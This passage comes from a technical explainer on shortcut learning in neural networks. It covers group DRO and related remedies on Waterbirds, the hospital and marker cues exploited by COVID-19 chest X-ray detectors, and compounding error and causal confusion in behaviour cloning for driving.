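where $\hat{R}_g(f)$ is the average training loss within group $g$. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high loss and trains the network more strongly on them. The developer must know the group of every training image, and therefore must already suspect that the background is a problem. The network doesn't need group labels when it classifies new images.

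This change alone may achieve little. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for both objectives. With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with either objective, although on Waterbirds group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%.

Group DRO worked much better with the strong penalty that had harmed standard training. The penalty stops the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. Standard training leaves them in the small groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing, so Sagawa and colleagues then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group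 accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

With careful tuning, extra weighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to the 91.4% that group DRO reached after a similar search over settings. On MultiNLI, however, it scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training.

Group DRO protects only the groups it is given. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group whose omission causes one of two problems. Either group DRO does no better than standard training on the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for those groups does worse than standard training on the omitted one. They do not prove that every omission does harm.

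### Using a model's mistakes to find the exceptions

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for the training images. A developer first trains a weak model, treats the images it gets wrong as likely exceptions, and trains a second model with extra weight on those images. The first model must be weak because a model that had memorised the exceptions would classify them correctly, and the developer could not use its mistakes to find them.

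Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training (MAT), which solves this problem with held-out predictions. They train two networks on random halves of the data, so that for each image there is a network that has not memorised it. Training then uses the loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar{p}_i),\ y_i\big),$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ contains the held-out probabilities for image $i$, adjusted for how often such predictions are right. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities.

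If the held-out network relies on the background, it might give probability 0.95 to the label of an ordinary image and 0.05 to that of an exception. With two classes, this shifts the margin by about $+2.94$ for the ordinary image and $-2.94$ for the exception. The ordinary image then starts with a gradient weight of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.5, so the new network learns little about the background from it. When the new network's own margin on the exception reaches 4, the exception still has a gradient weight of 0.26, compared with 0.018 in standard training.

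In a small simulation, Bayat and colleagues found that extra weight changed the path of training but not the final boundary, while a shift that grew with the size of the model's weights did change the final boundary. On Waterbirds, MAT also lowered the memorisation estimates and made them more similar across groups.

### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a classifier typically combines features extracted by earlier layers. Nanfack and Belilovsky cite a finding by Kirichenko and others that standard training captures both the core feature (the bird) and the spurious one (the background). A network that labels a duck in a forest "landbird" may therefore already extract the features needed to classify it correctly.

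One remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the last one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The background doesn't predict the type of bird in this set, so giving it much weight wouldn't improve the last layer's predictions. The developer needs group labels for this small set but not for the main training set.

Once the training loss reaches zero, training no longer pushes the network to rely on the bird, but the network may represent the bird anyway. The networks in these experiments usually started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which has many photographs of birds, so some of their information about birds probably came from that earlier training. Retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the earlier layers failed to extract, so a network trained from scratch on a few thousand images might have no better feature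 than the background for the last layer to use.

### Looking for features that stay stable

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cow-and-camel example, needs data from several environments, such as different countries or hospitals. It is meant to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If cows stand on grass more often in one country than in another, a classifier that relies on the ground needs a different level of confidence in each country, while one that relies on the animal can stay the same. The developer doesn't have to name the shortcut, but the shortcut's reliability must differ between environments.

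IRM's results depend on the group labels it is given. Gourabathina and colleagues ran it without group labels on two sets of patient records, and worst-group accuracy was lower than with standard training on both (89.9% against 93.3%, and 64.7% against 72.1%). On chest X-rays, IRM with labels for either race or gender reached a worst-group accuracy of about 71%, compared with 41.7% for standard training.

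### How the methods compare

The table gives results on Waterbirds. "Tuning" means that developers used group labels only to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

| Method | Use of group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Tuning | 97.3% | 72.6% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Standard training | None | 83.5% | 66.4% | Bayat and colleagues |
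| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 90.2% | 86.5% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% | Bayat and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | None | 88.9% | 71.2% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | None | 92.2% | 89.0% | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Memorisation-aware training | Tuning | 90.4% | 88.1% | Bayat and colleagues |
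| Memorisation-aware training | None | 90.4% | 88.1% | Bayat and colleagues |

The averages are not all comparable, because studies may weight the groups differently. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on this weighting, but it varies with the implementation, as the two rows for group DRO show. We should expect any remedy to reduce average accuracy somewhat. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves for its setting that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training source.

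Just Train Twice trains without group labels but needs them for its validation images, because its settings are chosen by worst-group accuracy. When Gourabathina and colleagues instead chose the settings by worst-class accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only about two points higher than with standard training. On CelebA it was nine points lower. On GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, it was 67.2%, compared with 93.3% for standard training.

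When Bayat and colleagues replaced the true validation groups with inferred ones, memorisation-aware training performed no worse on Waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, dropped from 74.0% to 68.1%. Without group labels, last-layer retraining did well on Waterbirds but reached only 73.7% on CelebA.

Independent comparisons have often been less favourable to new methods than the papers that introduced them. Using the influential DomainBed benchmark, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned standard training was hard to beat on data from new sources. This doesn't contradict the Waterbirds results, because DomainBed compares average accuracy on a new source, while the methods here are meant to improve accuracy on a particular weak group. Salaudeen and Koyejo's criticism that such benchmarks use mild shifts may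 also apply here.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested remedies under harsher conditions, with little data and very strong spurious correlations that were just as strong in the validation set. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explainable AI, a set of techniques for finding which parts of an input affect a model's answer.

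The most consistent method in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It uses software to change images slightly so that the classifier reverses its answer, then adds the altered images to the training set. For example, if replacing water with land changes the answer from "waterbird" to "landbird", the altered image keeps its "waterbird" label and gives the network a new exception to learn from. The ranking warrants caution because Bender helped to develop this method, and because the team applied group DRO to a network that was already biased, although developers typically use it from the start of training.

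The study's findings on labels depend less on that comparison. Most of the methods needed group labels, and an automated tool for finding groups worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny. The validation sets also had too few minority images to choose settings reliably. With ten exceptions to validate on, a single image changes worst-group accuracy by ten points, and a model whose true accuracy on exceptions is 80% could easily score 70% or 90%.

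## COVID-19 detectors that read the source of the X-ray

The remedies for Waterbirds depend on a few exceptions in the training data, such as waterbirds on land, but some medical datasets have no exceptions. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect it in chest X-rays, often taking all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach to find out what such networks learn.

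Their first dataset took its positives from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers' figures and from websites. Its negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before the disease appeared. Any consistent difference between the collections, whether in the patients, the machines or the image files, therefore predicted the diagnosis. A network could label every image correctly by recognising which collection it came from, but would make some errors if it looked for disease, because a patient can test positive and still have lungs that look normal. This is structural conflict, as with the surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions.

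Some standard remedies also fail when the source of an X-ray coincides with the diagnosis. Group DRO could not have protected infected patients at the NIH hospital, because the data contained none. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network to use only features that do not reveal an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work in this case, because features that do not reveal the source do not reveal the diagnosis either.

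### Ranking patients by hospital

Two years earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had studied a milder version of the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained networks on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on other X-rays from both sources and on X-rays from Indiana. About 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

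Like most medical studies, theirs reports the AUC, the same measure as for the joined images of digits and photographs. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of sick patients a model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake. This area equals the probability that a random positive image $x^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a random negative image $x^-$, with ties counting half:

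$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big[s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big].$$

Zech and colleagues tested a model that scored X-rays only by whether they came from Mount Sinai or the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.861 on held-out data without using the images. In the combined data, 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A model that scores every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0 has only two possible scores, so its AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86.

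The network they trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined test set. On Mount Sinai images alone it reached only 0.805, and on NIH images alone 0.733. Knowledge of the hospital is enough to account for the higher combined score. If we pair every positive image with every negative one, about 73% of the pairs join a Mount Sinai positive to an NIH negative. A network that ranked all Mount Sinai images above all NIH images would get every one of those pairs right. Another 18% of pairs lie within Mount Sinai and 7% within the NIH, where the network does as well as its separate scores indicate. The total is

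$$0.731 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 \approx 0.93,$$

which almost matches the measured value. (The remaining 2% of pairs join an NIH positive to a Mount Sinai negative, and this network would get them all wrong.)

A network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

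The team built five training sets to test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the networks to use this information. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, held-out images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
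| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on held-out images, but they did no better on the Indiana images. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the last two columns was statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

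Pooling data from several hospitals was not harmful in itself. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained on one hospital each, although these estimates are also imprecise. But the pooled network's score on the combined test set was misleading.

### Near-perfect scores on held-out X-rays

In the COVID-19 data, every X-ray in one collection came from a patient with the disease, and none in the other did. DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, the design that Zech's group and several COVID-19 detectors had also used. Their preprint reports an AUC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset, but only 0.76 on X-rays from Spain. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

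The Spanish images formed a second dataset. The team had expected it to contain fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region, around Valencia, and one research group had published both collections. But networks trained on it generalised at least as badly, scoring 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the first dataset.

The two Spanish collections still covered different periods, and one came from a single hospital while the other came from many. According to DeGrave and colleagues, 58.1% of the images in the positive collection were front-to-back views, in which the X-rays enter through the chest, compared with 4.7% in the negative collection. A model that used only the view would reach an AUC of about 0.77 on this dataset.

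Even data from one hospital can contain such differences. At Mount Sinai, networks trained by Zech and colleagues distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences in the images only when they looked through the X-rays after this result.

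### Finding the cues

A drop in AUC does not reveal which cues a network uses. DeGrave and colleagues looked for them in three ways, starting with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image $x$ with many reference images $x'$. It gives pixel $i$ the value

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

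where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In effect, the method blends the reference image gradually into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to the pixel along the way. For the two-weight model, the value for each input is its weight times its difference from the average reference. A cue that looks the same in the image and the references therefore gets no credit, however large its weight.

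The references were COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers too, and these had a different style in each collection. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations from the published figures, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look at these areas for signs of COVID-19. The maps remained similar when the team replaced the references with images from the other dataset.

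*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which some saliency maps hardly changed after researchers randomised the network's weights. This suggests that such maps partly show edges and other patterns in the image itself. Saliency maps also don't show what the network uses within a highlighted area.

#### Generated images with the opposite diagnosis

DeGrave and colleagues' second method was to generate counterfactual images, which are versions of an X-ray altered so that they should get a different answer. They used CycleGAN, which trains two image-editing networks together. One, $G$, turns negative X-rays into images that look like positive ones, and the other, $F$, does the reverse. Two further networks are trained to distinguish edited images from real ones, while $G$ and $F$ are trained to make that harder. An additional loss penalises differences between an original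 image $x$ and $F(G(x))$, the result of editing it in both directions. This discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the two collections.

When the editor turned COVID-negative images into COVID-positive ones, it made both lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 can. The data therefore contained real signs of the disease. But the editors also added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

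The edits show how the collections differ, but a classifier may not use every difference. The team therefore tested its classifiers on the edited images, and their answers reliably changed. The edits must have included enough of the cues the classifiers used to change those answers, but this result alone doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lungs and how much from the markers.

#### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

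For the third method, the team changed one suspected cue at a time. They swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's output was in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

| Change | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
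| Negative image given the marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Negative image with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

The shoulders mattered because they tended to appear at the upper border of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones, a difference in how patients stood that has no medical meaning.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so as a control the team made 1,000 similar changes for each row, using random patches of the same size. None of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the swapped marker did. In the other two rows, only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the score more than the real change did. This is good evidence that the network used these cues, although the table covers only three edits. No single edit clearly switched an image to the other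 diagnosis, which suggests that the network combined several cues.

### Whether the network or the data is to blame

A detector can do badly on an outside test for reasons other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. One possibility was that the large network had too much capacity. They trained AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network, from random weights. They also fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to 1,024 features from a DenseNet trained only on ImageNet photographs. Performance fell at least as much with both of these models. Training the network to predict only COVID-19, instead of COVID-19 and 14 other findings, did not help.

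Another possibility was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish images were labelled positive from a laboratory test alone. The team relabelled the Spanish data so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

The logistic regression is the most relevant result for end-to-end training because its features were fixed before any training on X-rays, and only the final linear layer learned from the COVID-19 data. It failed in the same way, so the failure does not depend on fitting the whole network to the diagnosis. Any method that minimises average error on these images can reduce that error by using the source, if its features reveal it. However, the frozen features came from a deep network trained end to end on photographs, so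 the experiment does not show how a system with hand-chosen features would behave.

One hand-designed step is to remove everything except the lungs from the X-ray. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) report in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that this removes the markers, but that earlier work still found shortcuts in the lung tissue. They suspected contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its software and affect the whole image.

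To test for this, they took 46,894 normal X-rays, split them at random into two classes and altered the contrast of one class, so a network trained to separate the classes could learn only contrast. They trained detectors for sharpness in the same way. Before using a detector, they checked that it scored about 0.5 on COVID-19 data without the shortcut and about 1 after they had added the shortcut.

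They then applied the detectors to COVIDx, a public dataset for training COVID-19 classifiers. The sharpness detector separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector reached 0.81, although neither had trained on images labelled for COVID-19. On three datasets that medical professionals compiled, the detectors had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues also trained one classifier on COVIDx and another on a dataset of similar size from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The positive and negative X-rays in the Henry Ford dataset came from the same hospitals and months.

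| Training data | Held-out AUC | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx classifier did far better on the ordinary test but much worse everywhere else. The problem was fixed mainly by changing how the data were collected. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust to a change of source. The cited study attributed this more to the datasets than to the design of the networks.

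DeGrave and colleagues also recommend changing the label, for instance by training a network to predict a numerical score for the visible signs of disease. This partly reverses the end-to-end approach, because a doctor specifies what the network should extract from the image. But using the source would still help the network predict the score if one collection contained all the severe cases.

### Cues that carry over between hospitals

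Zech and colleagues recommended external validation, in this case testing on data from many hospitals. Such testing revealed the COVID-19 detectors' reliance on shortcuts, but a good result would not have ruled shortcuts out, because a shortcut that works at both the old and the new hospital raises both scores.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the view on the other dataset. If more men than women tested positive in both datasets, a network could use sex to improve its score on the other dataset without detecting any disease. High shoulders may have been another such cue, because they were associated with positive images in both datasets. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This conclusion rests partly on the measured drop in performance between datasets,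 but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from cues that worked in both.

Recognising a cue in new X-rays helps a network only if the cue's link with the diagnosis also carries over. In the first dataset, front-to-back views made up 26% of the GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the NIH images, so they were a weak sign of a negative patient, but in Spain they were a strong sign of a positive one. Learning the first association would have made a network do worse in Spain, so the view cannot explain why the AUC there was as high as 0.76.

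Some shortcuts come from medical practice and therefore exist almost everywhere. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which is easy to see in an X-ray even when the collapsed lung is not. A network that looks for drains could do well at every hospital in a study, but Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss emergency patients who have no drain yet. These patients most need the diagnosis. A developer can find this error by testing separately on patients without drains, as in the stratified tests of the skin-condition classifier, but the average score at a new hospital may hide it.

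In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could classify chest X-rays with the lungs hidden. They covered a rectangle around the lungs in images from PadChest, the Spanish collection that had supplied DeGrave's negatives, and trained networks on the rest. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a logistic regression given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the view. Networks trained on complete images also did better when tested on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs.

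Some of the remaining information may have been legitimate. Fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask, and radiologists judge an enlarged heart mainly by looking at the heart, not the lungs. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs also leaves their shape visible. But pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a score of 0.74 with the lungs masked is hard to explain by the intended rule. Developers can run this test on a single dataset, so it can give them reason to suspect a shortcut even without outside data.

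### Edited X-rays and current models

Newer systems for reading X-rays often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Pretraining does not remove information about the patient or the hospital. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods for detecting shortcuts to the internal features of seven pretrained networks, using X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Between six and eight methods indicated that the features encoded the patient's sex. But three of the 13 also gave false positives on every artificial dataset without a shortcut. Excluding those three, three to five of the remaining ten methods indicated that the features encoded sex.

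Even when an alarm of this kind is correct, it shows only that the information is present. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may encode the scanner or hospital without relying on it for a diagnosis. Stronger evidence of reliance requires an experiment that changes the cue, as DeGrave's group did when they changed the markers by hand.

Cooke and colleagues automated such experiments with RoentMod, software that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray following written instructions. It combines RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a general image-editing method. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, they saw the added disease in 89% to 99% of the images, and the team dropped the other two diseases.

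The test starts with a normal X-ray. RoentMod adds one finding, such as a lung mass, and the team records how a diagnostic model's predictions for the other findings change. A model that recognised each condition by its own signs should mostly leave the others alone. All four of the models they tested instead raised their predictions for findings that nobody had asked the software to add:

- ElixrB, a foundation model, reacted most strongly. Its predictions for pneumonia and for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) typically rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when RoentMod added something else.
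- Ark+, another foundation model, relied least on such shortcuts, but an added lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.
- Two models from the TorchXRayVision library learned to predict many findings at once. The one trained on NIH images alone showed less of the effect than the one trained on several collections.

These models seem to have learned partly to recognise sick patients in general. That works in ordinary test data because sick patients often have several conditions. This shortcut relies on signs of real disease rather than on the markers, but it can still produce the wrong diagnosis.

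Part of the reaction may be legitimate. The radiologists often saw an enlarged heart when RoentMod had added another condition, including in 92% of the images with added oedema, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those cases would have been right. The edited images may also contain traces of the software. Zhang, Griner and colleagues' contrast detector almost perfectly separated real X-rays from images made by RoentGen, on which RoentMod is built. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that edits may include changes that people cannot see. Neither problem easily explains why added oedema would affect predictions of a hernia, but both make the size of the effect uncertain.

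The team then trained a new model on NIH X-rays and edited versions of them. Each edited X-ray should look roughly the same as its original except for the added finding, so the general appearance of a sick patient is less useful for telling the findings apart. The team reports AUC gains of 3% to 19% in internal tests and, for five of the six findings, 1% to 11% in external tests. The table compares the new model with the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real NIH images.

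| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

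Except for hernia, the gains in Spain were much smaller than those at the NIH. RoentGen was trained on a large collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, so some of the improvement may also come from that extra information rather than from removing a shortcut. Ark+ did far better on PadChest, with 0.877 for pneumonia, but the paper lists Ark+ among the models trained on all the collections, so its training data may have included PadChest.

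All these tests used public archives, so they cannot show how often shortcuts lead to wrong diagnoses in hospitals. Zech and colleagues had called for prospective tests, which follow a system in use at several sites and measure whether diagnoses improve.

The new model also learned a shortcut from the edited images. RoentMod had added exactly one finding to each image, so the presence of one finding was evidence against the others. The model therefore underestimated a finding when another was present, which is a problem for patients who have, for example, both pneumonia and an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the model during training.

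## Driving policies learned from human demonstrations

A car that steers slightly wrong has a different view of the road a moment later, and its next decision depends on that view. Mistakes can therefore lead to further mistakes, whereas a wrong answer about one X-ray doesn't change the next X-ray. The feedback in driving also creates new shortcuts, because the car's inputs contain traces of its earlier actions.

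A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on recordings of an expert. In driving, the inputs are observations such as camera images, and the labels are the driver's actions, such as steering and braking. Dean Pomerleau used this method in 1989 for ALVINN, a small neural network that followed a road. The method is attractive because people produce the labels whenever they drive, and because the system can learn without crashing. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, needs either a good simulator or many real attempts.

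### How small errors compound

The held-out guarantee in the first section holds only if the test examples come from the same source as the training data. The expert's actions determine which situations appear in the recordings, but the policy's own actions determine which ones come up once it drives, so this condition can fail. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty for mistakes can then grow with the square of the task's length.

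Suppose a task takes $T$ decisions and the loss at each step is at most 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action at step $t$ when the expert has driven up to that point, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a familiar situation. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
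2. After the mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went. The training data guarantee nothing there. In the worst case every step from then on has the full cost of 1, which adds up to $T-t+1$.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives a bound on the extra cost:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

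A car that makes ten decisions a second and errs in one in 10,000 of the expert's situations makes 0.06 mistakes on average in a recorded minute, or 600 decisions. If the errors are equally likely at every step, the sum on the left is about 18. Over two minutes, the average on the recording doubles to 0.12, while the sum quadruples to about 72. The sum reaches the bound of $T^2\varepsilon$, which is 36 for one minute, if all the errors fall on the first decision.

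The bound is a worst case, although some tasks reach it. A driver who has drifted towards the kerb can usually steer back, and a policy that had learned to do this would be off course for only a few steps after a mistake. But good drivers seldom drift, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery.

### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. They then let the policy drive, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it encounters, add these answers to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

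The guarantee for DAgger replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the policies reached, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and an error rate of one in 10,000 adds 0.3 to the total cost over the minute. If a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

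Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. With ordinary behaviour cloning, training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so the data contained no examples of getting past an obstacle from right next to it.

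Both policies were linear models, so compounding error does not require a deep network. DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert to label situations caused by a half-trained policy. The process is only tedious in a game, but it may be dangerous in traffic.

### The brake light on the dashboard

A policy can also fail in an ordinary situation because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving policies. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard hidden. Both fit the demonstrations well, but the policy with more information drives worse because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

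An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour the light. In ten minutes, a driver makes 6,000 decisions and brakes ten times for three seconds each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong once as each braking begins, because the light is still off, and once just after it ends, because the light is still on. The rule therefore makes 20 errors, or 0.33%. A rule based on pedestrians and traffic might be wrong 1% of the time, because people vary in how soon they react. The light would then be the better predictor, as the ground was for half-hidden animals, and it would also predict better on held-out recordings from the same driver.

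On the road, the brake light comes on only after the policy brakes. A policy that brakes only when the light is already on would therefore never brake, even with an error rate of 0.33% on recordings.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion. The previous situation and the driver's previous action influence both the light and the driver's next action, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. Switching the light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes would show whether the light causes braking. In the notation of causal inference, the policy needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of action $A$ when an experimenter sets the observation to $X$, but behaviour cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of $A$ when $X$ occurs without intervention.

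Statistical methods for finding causes in passive recordings do not reliably help. One such method tests whether an input helps predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this test on MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car must get up a hill, after adding the previous action to the inputs as a distraction. The first two columns of figures give shared information in bits.

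| Input | Information about the expert's action | The same, once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second real cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (irrelevant) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In this task, the past fully determines the car's present state. Once the past is known, none of the inputs adds much information, so the test would indicate that nothing in the present causes the action. Many parts of a driving scene are similarly predictable from the past.

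The recordings in the brake-light example include ten moments when the driver starts to brake with the light off. Like the waterbirds on land, these moments are evidence against the shortcut. A network may learn from them to look at pedestrians, but it may also memorise them, or keep relying on the light and make ten errors in 6,000.

### Worse driving with more information

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper and three Atari games. They trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with or without access to the previous action. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But those with access to the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never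 did. In Pong, the policies with access had lower held-out loss but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and others compared two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-like score on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
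| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

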